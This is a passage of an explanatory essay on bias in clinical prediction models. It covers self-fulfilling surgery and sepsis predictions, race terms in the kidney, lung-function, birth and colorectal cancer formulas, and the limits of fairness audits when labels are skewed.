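| Survival once the hospital follows the model | 70% | 30% |

The model's prediction for group B is correct, because 42% of its patients did survive. But this doesn't mean that these patients are poor candidates for surgery. An operation raises a patient's chance of survival by 40 percentage points in either group, and group B's survival is lower only because surgeons operated on fewer of its patients.

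Suppose the hospital can operate on 1,000 of the next 2,000 patients and chooses those with the best predicted survival. It operates on everyone in group A and nobody in group B. The total number of survivors stays at 1,000, but group A has 120 more survivors and group B has 120 fewer.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, warn about this situation. If a group has received worse care, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for it, and doctors who then withhold treatment because it is scarce or seems futile will bring those outcomes about.

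### Predictions that come true because doctors believe them

The usual check on a model in use would not reveal the harm to group B. The model's AUC rises from 0.58 before the hospital adopts it to 0.70 afterwards, because the hospital withholds surgery from the patients with the lower prediction and more of them die as a result.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on its predictions, and harmful if some group does worse than before. Their main example involves no past inequality. A cancer centre that has given radiotherapy to all patients near the end of life wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. The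 centre therefore withdraws radiotherapy from the patients who benefited and continues it for patients who don't, while the model's AUC rises.

Their proofs establish what a change in AUC means in a simple setting, where the model has one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
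|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high risk of harm | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a high risk of harm | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The top row applies to many preventive treatments. If a model identifies people likely to have a heart attack and a drug then prevents their heart attacks, fewer high-scoring patients have one and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because of the lower AUC would lose a tool that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

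Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran a numerical experiment to find out whether harmful self-fulfilling models need extreme conditions. The feature occurred in 20% or 50% of patients and multiplied the odds of the outcome by between 1.1 and 2.5. They varied the effect of the treatment and, for their main results, kept only the settings where it helped on average. Some models were still harmful while their AUC rose, in some cases by more than 0.1. This happened even when the treatment worked about equally well in patients with and without the feature. The experiment shows that harmful models can arise under ordinary conditions, but not how often they do in hospitals. The closest real example in the paper is the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The researchers didn't measure whether this use of the score has harmed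 anyone.

Calibration initially seems more informative than the AUC. In the surgery example, the model predicts survival of 58% and 42%, but actual survival becomes 70% and 30%. But a useful model also loses its calibration, because it changes what happens to patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it, either doctors treat the same patients as before or the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose care changed.

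### When a model helps to make its next training data

Hospitals often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model on recent records. In the surgery example, the new model predicts 70% survival for group A and 30% for group B. It is perfectly calibrated and stays so because the hospital keeps operating on the same group. But the difference in survival between the groups has grown from 16 percentage points to 40. Worse, the recent records no longer include any group B patients who had the operation, so nobody could learn from them that 70% of such patients would survive it.

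This is a feedback loop in which the model influences care, care influences outcomes, and the outcomes become the labels for the next model. Baumann describes such loops as the way biases grow over time, but the loops don't always settle into a stable pattern. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain set of features die without a treatment and 10% die with it, and that doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. The first model predicts 30%, so doctors treat these patients and 10% die. A second model, trained only on the new records, predicts 10%, so doctors stop the treatment and 30% die again. The second model repeats the asthma mistake, but here the misleading pattern in the records came from treatment prompted by the first model's correct predictions.

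Feedback can also change the labels without changing anyone's health, for example when a stroke score leads doctors to scan frequent visitors more often. Sepsis models carry a similar risk because an alert can prompt the tests and antibiotics that hospitals use to define sepsis.

### Do sepsis models repeat what doctors already suspect?

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use models that are supposed to warn doctors before they notice it themselves. The best-known is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, whose record software covers about half of American patients. Its first version gave every patient a new score every 20 minutes and used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A patient already on antibiotics is more likely to have sepsis, but the doctor who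 prescribed them doesn't need the warning.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers therefore scored a sepsis prediction model at three successively earlier cut-offs.

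| Predictions that count | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, flagged patients were about as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. Counting only predictions made before fluids had little effect on the AUC, which was 0.61. Counting only those made before blood cultures, which doctors order when they strongly suspect sepsis, lowered it the most, to 0.53. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that some of the data encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

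Some of the fall occurs simply because a model has less information about a patient early in the stay. At the first sign of treatment, the median sepsis patient had 22 orders on file, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model without any orders, using vital signs, nurses' scores, age and similar facts. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, suggests that perhaps three fifths of the Epic model's fall would have happened without doctors' orders. The method may also slightly understate performance, because it used the highest score in each stay, and patients without sepsis usually had more hours in which to reach a high one.

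According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in clinical use and reported benefits for patients. This could be true even if the AUC is right, because an alert might speed up treatment for a patient whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis but hasn't yet treated.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals tune to their own records, and it performs much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they excluded predictions made after doctors' first relevant order. When the model caught a case, its warning typically came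 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

Doctors in that study could see the alerts, which might have changed their orders and therefore the labels. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. A Boston health system avoided the problem by hiding the scores from its staff. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 visits there (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The AUC didn't drop when they counted only predictions made before blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test. The share of flagged patients who had sepsis seems to have gone up with the lactate cut-off, which suggests that it also changed the mix of patients.

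The criticism that the model echoes doctors therefore applies much more to the first version than to the second. But both studies of the second version have a weakness in comparing groups. Their main definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection, which the researchers identified from cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counts as not having it. Wong and colleagues found no unexplained differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, but their check could not detect whether doctors tend to miss sepsis in a particular group.

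The recorded onset time for sepsis is also late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model can therefore predict sepsis several hours before the recorded onset and still do so later than a good doctor would have recommended treatment.

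Doctors' actions can be informative even without any medical measurements. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models using only administrative data and the care team's activity came close to the published performance of models that used the full record. Yang and colleagues point out that this is legitimate, because the orders are already on file when the model makes its prediction. But a model that depends on them can't be expected to work before anyone is worried about the patient. If doctors become worried later about one group of patients, the model's warnings for that group will also come later.

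### Is an accurate prediction of an unjust outcome biased?

The surgery model predicts that 42% of group B will survive, and 42% do. Whether the model is biased depends partly on how the word is defined, but the answer affects what a hospital should fix.

The best argument against calling this bias is that bias means error, and here the records are right and the model matches them. On this view, the hospital's mistake was using the model to answer the wrong question. In the slides for Caruana (2022), *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care that hospitals actually give. Raising group B's prediction to 58% would give the insurer a false number and hide the clearest sign that surgeons operate on too few patients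 in group B.

The best argument for calling this bias is that the hospital wanted a model to help choose patients for surgery. It therefore needs to know how patients would fare with an operation and how much the operation would help, not how they would fare under past surgeons' habits. Recorded survival is only a proxy label for this, as cost was for illness. It is 12 percentage points too low for group A and 28 too low for group B. Even a perfect learner with unlimited records would repeat both errors, so this is data bias in the strict sense.

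Suresh and Guttag's category of historical bias is broader, since it doesn't require any error. It seems too broad for a hospital deciding what to repair, because it would also cover the accurate diabetes predictions for a poor district, where lowering the residents' scores would only make them miss blood tests.

Whether the recorded outcome is a skewed label depends on whether the prediction will guide the same treatment that shaped the outcome. When a hospital uses the prediction to choose patients for surgery, Y* is survival with the operation, and the recorded outcome is a skewed label. The calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean is a similar case. For an insurer, as with the cost model, the recorded outcome is the right target, and an accurate prediction of it is unbiased even if the care is unjust.

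One strong argument for the accurate model still stands: anyone can check its figure of 42% against next year's records, while a figure for survival with surgery is partly a guess about operations that never took place. That guess depends on why surgeons did not operate on most of group B. If they chose the fittest 300 patients, and only 50% of the other 700 would have survived with an operation, the correct figure for the whole group is 56%, not 70%.

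## Whether to include race when the data are skewed

The surgery model used data that distinguished group A from group B. If the analysts removed every trace of the group from that data, the model would predict 50% survival for everyone, and the hospital would have no reason to prefer group A. A race adjustment, by contrast, changes the result of a clinical formula or model according to the patient's recorded race. Many doctors and researchers want to remove these adjustments from medicine. Whether removing one helps patients depends on what race stands for in that formula or model.

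### What a race term can stand for

A model gives race a weight whenever race helps to predict the label. The weight may reflect a biological difference, real or supposed. It may reflect unequal care or living conditions, or it may make up for features that are less accurate in one group. The size of the weight doesn't show which of these explains it.

Two earlier examples lead to opposite advice. In one, a pulse oximeter missed more cases of low oxygen in group B, and the hospital used the reading to predict who would get worse. In the other, doctors tested fewer of the sick patients in group B, and analysts counted untested patients as healthy.

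| Source of the error | Group B's predicted risk without a group term | With a group term | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oximeter (a feature), after a normal reading | 7.1% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Undertesting (the label) | 6.5% | 5% | 10% |

The labels in the oximeter example are correct, so the model can learn from them how reassuring a normal reading is in each group. In the undertesting example, the labels are wrong, and a group term lets the model learn how often doctors miss the disease in group B. Deleting the term in that example helps group B but hurts group A, whose predicted risk falls from 8% to 6.5% when its true risk is 10%.

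If the race term stands for unequal care, the decision to include it depends on whether the prediction will guide the same care that shaped the outcome, as with the surgery model. If it stands for biology, it assigns every member of a group the group's average, so it is wrong for anyone who differs from that average. The kidney formula is the best-known example.

### How the kidney formula came to include race

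Healthy kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product of muscle, out of the blood. Measuring the filtration rate directly requires an infusion and timed samples, so laboratories estimate it from the level of creatinine in the blood. This estimate is called the eGFR, and a lower number means worse kidney function.

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the race term to a 1999 equation. Its developers used data on 1,628 patients from a study of diet and kidney disease. Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than White participants with the same measured kidney function, age and sex. The developers therefore multiplied the equation's result for Black patients by 1.21, and cited studies in which Black people had more muscle on average. A new equation in 2009 used more data and lowered the multiplier to 1.159.

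The evidence for the race multiplier was weak in several places. Staff in the diet study assigned ethnicity by skin colour, and the analysts counted 127 Hispanic, Asian and other patients as White. Mohottige and colleagues add that the muscle studies relied on convenience samples and unvalidated measurements. Many of the Black participants whose data were used to develop the 2009 equation came from a single study of people with hypertension. That study included no people with diabetes, and nearly half of its participants had incomes below $15,000 a year. The multiplier also worked badly in South Africa and Ghana, and it substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe. If it had reflected a biological trait shared by all Black people, it would have worked better in these populations.

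### One blood test and three results

The 2009 equation gives a 50-year-old man with a very high creatinine level of 3.7 mg/dL an eGFR of about 18. If he is recorded as Black, the equation multiplies this by 1.159, which gives about 21. American patients who are not yet on dialysis start building up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower, so the race term keeps this man from qualifying.

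With the term, he qualifies only when his unadjusted result falls to 17.3 (20 / 1.159). If it falls by 2 points a year, the extra drop of 2.7 points takes about 16 months.

In 2021, researchers published an equation without race. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives it as

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

where Scr is the creatinine level, κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. For this man, the first bracket equals 1 and the rest comes to 142 × 0.183 × 0.733, or about 19.

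| Equation | If his record says he is Black | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 21 | 18 |
| 2009, with the term deleted | 18 | 18 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 19 | 19 |

If the 2009 data were representative, Black men with these blood results would have an average filtration rate of about 21 and other men about 18. A formula without race gives them all the same estimate, and 19 is too low for the first group and slightly too high for the second. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests in diabetes, describes errors in both directions. Deleting the multiplier without refitting the rest of the equation leads to a larger underestimate for Black adults, according to research cited in *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*. Refitting therefore makes the underestimate for Black adults smaller but introduces an overestimate for other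 adults.

So the race term did contain information about creatinine, at least in American data. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends the biological explanation with a national survey in which muscle mass was on average 11% greater among Black than White Americans. But if muscle mass explains the difference, a formula could include it instead of race. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, a British study, cites an American cohort in which adding measures of body composition reduced the race-related bias from 20% to 3.3%. That result supports the idea that average body composition differed between Black and White people in this cohort, but measuring it directly removes most of the need for a race term.

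Another blood marker, cystatin C, is less affected by muscle than creatinine is. *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR* (2021) reports that a formula with both markers and no race term was more accurate than race-free formulas with either marker alone, and left smaller differences between Black and other participants. However, cystatin C tests cost more than creatinine tests, and many clinics can't get them.

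### Giving back the lost waiting time

The American transplant network banned race-based kidney formulas on July 27, 2022 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). The ban did not restore waiting time that patients had already lost, so the network told hospitals to search old records for Black patients whose eGFR had been above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or lower without it, and to backdate their waiting time. The board approved this requirement unanimously, and it took effect on January 5, 2023 (UNOS, *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*).

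Khazanchi and colleagues examined the results in 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black. According to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026), 21,119 candidates had received extra time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate for everyone else didn't change significantly. Both rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month, so the relative gain for Black candidates seems to have lasted.

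The study compared rates before and after a date, and something else might have changed at the same time, though the lack of a similar jump among other candidates makes that less likely. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* adds that the rate rose both for Black patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and for those who joined after. The study counted transplants and did not measure whether patients lived longer.

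Fewer than one in three Black candidates got any time back, which surprised Khazanchi. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) gives two possible reasons. Some patients had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, and some hospitals had fewer resources for finding old laboratory results, often from other health systems. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one transplant centre received extra time, while 104 did not because the required laboratory results were missing. The remedy was therefore also biased by its data, because patients could prove that the formula had delayed them only with a blood test from before their kidneys failed, and those who had seen doctors least were the least likely to have one.

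### Lung volume and births after a caesarean

Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out, and software compares the result with the amount an equation predicts for the person's age, sex and height. In the surveys used to develop these equations, Black Americans blew out less air on average than White Americans of the same height. Commonly used equations therefore lowered the expected amount for Black patients by 10% to 15%.

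Suppose the expected volume is 4.0 litres for a White patient and, after a 12% reduction, 3.52 litres for a Black patient. If each blows out 3.0 litres, the White patient reaches 75% of the expected volume and the Black patient 85%. Many doctors treat less than 80% as a sign of disease, so only the White patient's result would concern them.

The racial difference in average lung function might come partly from body proportions, since people of the same height can have longer legs and shorter chests. It might also come from polluted air, poverty or childhood illness, in which case adjusting for race means treating damage as normal. A spirometer can't separate these causes. Removing the race term makes the same reading look worse for Black patients. That may bring earlier treatment or disability payments, but it may also lead a surgeon to judge a patient with lung cancer too weak for an operation.

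The American Thoracic Society has changed its advice on the race-based equations. The NYC Health Department's coalition against race adjustment had lobbied for the change, and the department counts it among the coalition's successes in an evaluation. In its first two years, the coalition got race removed from one of its three priority formulas across seven health systems.

The birth calculator estimates the chance that a woman who has had a caesarean will give birth vaginally if she tries labour. Its developers fitted it to past births, in which Black and Hispanic women succeeded less often. Marital status and insurance type also predicted success, but the developers left them out and kept race, so the calculator gives Black and Hispanic women lower estimates. *Race Correction in Clinical Calculations* warns that these estimates might discourage them from trying labour and add to their already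 high rate of caesareans.

Here the race term most plausibly stands for unequal care and living conditions. Success depends partly on the doctor, who decides when a slow labour should end in surgery. If doctors gave up sooner on Black women, the calculator's lower chance of success for them reflects that habit. One could defend the term on the grounds that a woman deserves to know her chances under the care she will actually get, but an average over other hospitals in earlier years is a poor guide to those chances. A doctor who trusts the low figure may also be quicker to operate. In 2021 the developers published a version without race.

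### When family history is less informative

In all three formulas, the race term made care less likely or later for some Black patients. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, describe a case where a race term did the reverse. They predicted the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, 69.1% of them Black. Most of the participants had joined the study through community health centres.

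Family history is a standard predictor of colorectal cancer. Among Black participants, 5.9% reported a close relative with the disease and 7.2% had an unknown family history, compared with 8.4% and 4.4% of White participants. Yet Black participants had a slightly higher rate of the disease themselves (1.5% compared with 1.3%), which suggests that some of their relatives' cancers went unreported.

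Zink and colleagues fitted one model without race and another that included race and let the weight of family history differ by race. Multiplying the published weights gives the odds of cancer in each model, relative to White participants who reported no family history.

| | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported family history | 1 | 1 |
| White, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
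| Black, no reported family history | 1 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Including race improved calibration in both groups. The AUC hardly changed, rising from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. But if doctors used the model with race to offer screening to the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 74.4% of those chosen would be Black, compared with 66.1% using the model without race.

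Poor data on family history can explain only part of this. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people have an affected relative, which doubles their risk from 1% to 2%. If half of them don't report it, the 950 people without a reported history include 10 future cancers, so their risk is 1.05% instead of 1%. That is a 5% increase, far smaller than the 38% in the table. The 50 people who do report a history still have a risk of 2%, so family history should remain a strong predictor among Black participants, but in the study it predicted nothing. Many reports may have been wrong as well as missing, or the result may be partly due to chance, since only about 50 Black participants with a reported family history can have developed the cancer.

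The race term in this model therefore seems to make two adjustments. The separate weights for family history adjust for the quality of the data, while the general increase of 38% probably reflects differences in screening, access to care and environment, as Zink and colleagues suggest. That increase must account for most of the change in who gets flagged, because 94% of Black participants reported no family history. There is still a practical case for including the term, since these participants did get more cancer and screening could help them. The study is weaker evidence about data quality than its title implies, although the results held when the researchers adjusted for income, education and insurance and when they coded family history in other ways.

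Khor and colleagues (2023) found a similar benefit in predicting whether colorectal cancer would return after treatment. They used the records of 4,230 patients of one Californian health system to compare four approaches: leaving race and ethnicity out, adding them as a feature, weighting clinical features differently in each group, and building a separate model for each group. Kennedy reports in *Omitting Race, Ethnicity from Risk Models May Lead to Health Disparities* that the model without race was less well calibrated for minority patients than for White patients and missed a larger share of their recurrences (a higher false-negative rate). Adding race and ethnicity as a feature reduced these differences. The two more complicated approaches did not, perhaps because some groups were too small.

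All the patients belonged to the same health system, which removes some of the differences in access to care that affect other studies. But doctors still have to look for a recurrence before they can record it. If some groups had fewer follow-up scans, the predictions would match recorded recurrences better than actual ones. Zink and colleagues similarly caution that race terms in general may not help when the label itself is biased.

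### Deleting the column may leave the pattern

Suppose a hospital removes race from the model in the undertesting example but keeps each patient's district. Recorded risk is 8% in group A and 5% in group B, and the groups are equally large. In the east of the city live 80% of group B and 20% of group A, and everyone else lives in the west. The model learns a risk of 5.6% for the east and 7.4% for the west, so it gives group A an average of 7.0% and group B an average of 6.0%. About a third of the original gap remains because district partly reveals group. A model with many such features can reproduce more of the gap. The cost algorithm also produced its skewed scores without race among its inputs.

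Even vital signs carry some information about race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the recorded race or ethnicity of intensive-care patients from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients by diagnosis, sex, age and severity of illness. The best model reached an AUC of 0.74.

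Much of the information came from the oximeter. Without blood pressure data, models with oximeter readings reached 0.72 and models with oxygen levels measured in the artery reached 0.60. Blood pressure readings from an arm cuff (0.64) and from a line in the artery (0.63) gave almost the same result. How often staff took the measurements gave little information (0.57).

These models were trained to predict race, and a model trained to predict death would use the same pattern only if it helped predict death. An AUC of 0.74 also leaves many patients misclassified, and among patients with heart failure the best model was no better than guessing. But hospital models usually have hundreds of features, and nobody can delete them all. Removing the oximeter reading would hide some information about race, but also the patient's oxygen level.

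In *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) analyse four ways race correction can enter a model and argue that the intuitive fix fails in each, often because of effects that remain in old data. The examples in the last column apply their argument to the cases above.

| How race enters | Intuitive fix | What can remain |
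|---|---|---|
| A feature already contains a race correction | Recalculate it without the correction | Late referrals that the old kidney results caused |
| Race is a feature | Delete it | Outcomes that reflect unequal care |
| Other features reveal race | Delete those too | A less accurate model, for example one without oxygen levels |
| Each race has its own model | Use one model for everyone | Records of care that the separate models guided |

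The first row matters for any hospital that trains a model on records from before 2022. Its analysts can recompute every eGFR from the stored creatinine in an afternoon, but they can't change when a patient first saw a kidney specialist, so a model that predicts kidney failure will still learn from patients who saw one too late. Abdalla and colleagues call for fixes that suit each context and for models whose reasoning people can inspect.

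### Two positions, step by step

Supporters and opponents of race terms often fail to address each other's points because each side has a different formula in mind. Their arguments are roughly as follows.

| Step | For removing race | For keeping it where it improves predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race is a social category and a poor measure of biology. | A social category can still predict health and the quality of data. |
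| 2 | Race terms turn weak studies and unequal treatment into expected values. | Without race, a model can be systematically wrong about one group. |
| 3 | Those expected values keep care from patients who need it. | Patients whose risk is underestimated miss screening and follow-up. |
| 4 | So formulas should leave out race and measure the causes. | So race should stay until something better replaces it. |

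The two claims in the first step are compatible. In 2021, two American kidney organisations declared race "a social, not a biological, construct", and Mohottige and colleagues deny that it is a suitable stand-in for creatinine levels. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* disputes this for muscle mass. But even if Americans' muscle mass differs on average by race, the average is a poor guide to the muscle mass of a thin patient or an athlete. Race can still predict who breathed polluted air or whose family history is incomplete, even if it has no biological meaning.

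On the second step, each side is right about some formulas. The birth calculator did turn past outcomes into an expectation, and the cancer model without race did underestimate risk for Black participants. The supporters' claim holds only if "wrong" means wrong about the disease, a condition they don't always state. When analysts measure accuracy against a skewed label, as in the undertesting example, a race term improves the measured accuracy but makes predictions for the neglected group worse.

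The third step is to work out which patients are harmed, which depends on what a high or low result leads to. The kidney and lung terms made Black patients look healthier, which could delay their care. A widely used American calculator of heart disease risk does the opposite. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* explains that it estimates a higher risk for Black patients than for otherwise similar patients, which may lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. KFF adds that a nationally used version has made the race term optional. Dropping the term would spare some Black patients statins they don't need, but others would miss out on statins that would help them.

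The positions come closest on the last step, since both prefer a direct measurement to race. A toolkit from the Digital Medicine Society responds to the argument that race makes care more individual by recommending the most relevant, evidence-based factors instead of broad racial categories. This is good advice for estimating kidney function, because cystatin C can be measured, but it doesn't help when a patient's family history is incomplete because a grandmother died of an undiagnosed cancer.

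The case for keeping a race term is therefore strongest when the label is reliable, nobody can measure the underlying cause, and a higher score leads to help for the patient. Colorectal cancer screening comes fairly close to meeting all three conditions. The kidney term does not, because its underlying cause can be measured, and neither does the birth calculator, because its label is unreliable. The case is less clear for lung function, because nobody knows how much of the difference in averages between racial groups is due to damage.

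### What hospitals do now

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) describes a growing shift away from tools that use race among specialties and institutions. Early in this shift, a study cited by the trade magazine For The Record identified 48 clinical calculators with race terms, only seven of which had been modified to leave race out. Those seven include the three in this section and the heart risk calculator.

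McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that American health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the federation of European laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate results for Black patients, and recommends wider use of cystatin C. The 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 would therefore have an eGFR of 18 from a laboratory that follows the European advice and 19 from one that uses the 2021 equation.

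## What an audit can show about the source of a skew

The case for keeping race in a model depends on whether the label is reliable, which the records usually don't show. Suppose 10% of patients in group A and 5% in group B have a recorded diagnosis. Group B may be healthier, or the groups may be equally ill and doctors may miss half the cases in group B. As in the diabetes example, if no recorded diagnosis is false, the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases diagnosed. A recorded rate of 5% could therefore mean a true rate of 5% with every case diagnosed, or a true rate of 10% with half of them diagnosed. More patients from the same clinics would not help, because one equation can't determine two unknowns. Statisticians call the true rate non-identifiable here because different values fit the data equally well.

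Most audits compare predictions with the recorded label. Imagine auditing two models, one that predicts 5% for group B and one that predicts 10%.

| | If group B is healthier | If doctors miss half of group B's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate in group B | 5% | 5% |
| True rate in group B | 5% | 10% |
| Model that predicts 5% | Passes, rightly | Passes, wrongly |
| Model that predicts 10% | Fails, rightly | Fails, wrongly |

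The results are the same in both columns, because the audit uses only the recorded rate.

The records do put limits on how common the illness is in each group. If every recorded diagnosis is correct, at least 10% of group A and at least 5% of group B are ill. If the hospital also knows from another source that doctors find at least 40% of cases in each group, then at most 25% of group A (10 / 0.4) and at most 12.5% of group B (5 / 0.4) are ill. These ranges overlap, so the hospital still doesn't know which group has more illness.

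### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, apply this argument to medical images. They divide what an image shows into signs of disease and signs of the patient's group, such as skin colour or the traces of a particular hospital's scanner. They call a dataset unbiased if the signs of the group add nothing to the prediction once the signs of disease are known:

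P(Y = 1 | signs of disease, signs of group) = P(Y = 1 | signs of disease)

The equation can fail because the disease is more common in one group, because it looks different there, or because people label it differently. Jones and colleagues call these prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities, and give two invented examples of each.

| Disparity | A difference the model should learn | A difference it should not learn |
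|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Racial groups differ in access to skin clinics, which skews how common cancer looks in each group's data |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Doctors in one area refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of the disease |
| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis from a CT scan | A program that turns written reports into labels makes more mistakes in one language than in another |

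An auditor can't tell the two examples in each row apart using only the data. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining a hospital without the bias and asking whether the difference would remain. Older people would still have more Alzheimer's disease, but a difference in access to skin clinics would disappear. Answering this takes medical knowledge and sometimes an ethical judgement.

Their criterion covers more than gaps between the records and the truth. For example, age violates the equation for Alzheimer's disease even if every record is correct. Undertesting is an annotation disparity when analysts count untested patients as healthy, because equally ill patients then get different labels.

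### What fairness measures take for granted

A fairness measure, such as the difference in sensitivity, compares a model's output between groups. Matos and colleagues found 63 such measures in their review, 48 of which depend on the recorded label. They argue that using one of these 48 is justified if the labels represent the population acceptably well.

The other 15 measures don't use the label, and often compare the share of patients the model flags in each group. They rest on the assumption that the groups are equally sick instead of an assumption about the labels, so a perfectly accurate model fails if one group really is sicker. In the example above, the model that predicts 10% for both groups would satisfy such a measure in either column of the table, although its predictions are right in only one of them.

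Some fairness measures require a model to be equally accurate for every group. Even the best possible model makes more mistakes in a group whose disease is harder to detect, so a difference in accuracy doesn't show that anyone built the model badly.

Jones and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a fairness measure assumes something about causes, whether or not they say so. For any dataset, one can construct opposing causal explanations that fit equally well, and a measure that suits one will be wrong for the other. They allow that statistical tests might be enough to identify the source of a skew in a field where all datasets have the same known causal structure. They don't think medical imaging is such a field, because scanners, patients and diagnostic habits vary too much.

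Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, extend the argument to methods that try to remove information about a patient's group from a neural network. They prove that if the test records come from the same source as the training records, such a method can't remove group information that an ordinary model would use without also losing useful information. An ordinary test on held-out records will therefore tend to favour the unmodified model, even when the information it uses reflects a bias.

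Jones and Glocker also report an experiment on how much of a labelling error reaches a model. In each of 11 comparisons, they took one group in the training data, such as women or people aged 60 and over, and relabelled a random 25% of its ill patients as healthy. They then tested the models on the original labels. The damage depended on how easily a network could recognise the group from the image, because a perfect learner's prediction is a weighted average:

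P(Y = 1 | x) = sum over groups of P(Y = 1 | x, group) × P(group | x)

Suppose a certain kind of image always means disease, and a fifth of patients with such images belong to the mislabelled group. A model that can't distinguish this group from other patients learns a risk of 95% for everyone, while a model that distinguishes it perfectly learns 75% for the mislabelled group and 100% for the rest.

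The results fit this explanation. Where networks recognised the group with an AUC below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as recognition improved. The AUC for recognising a patient's sex was 0.64 from photographs of the retina and 0.99 from chest X-rays, so a model is especially likely to learn errors in the labels of chest X-rays.

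### The chest X-ray dispute

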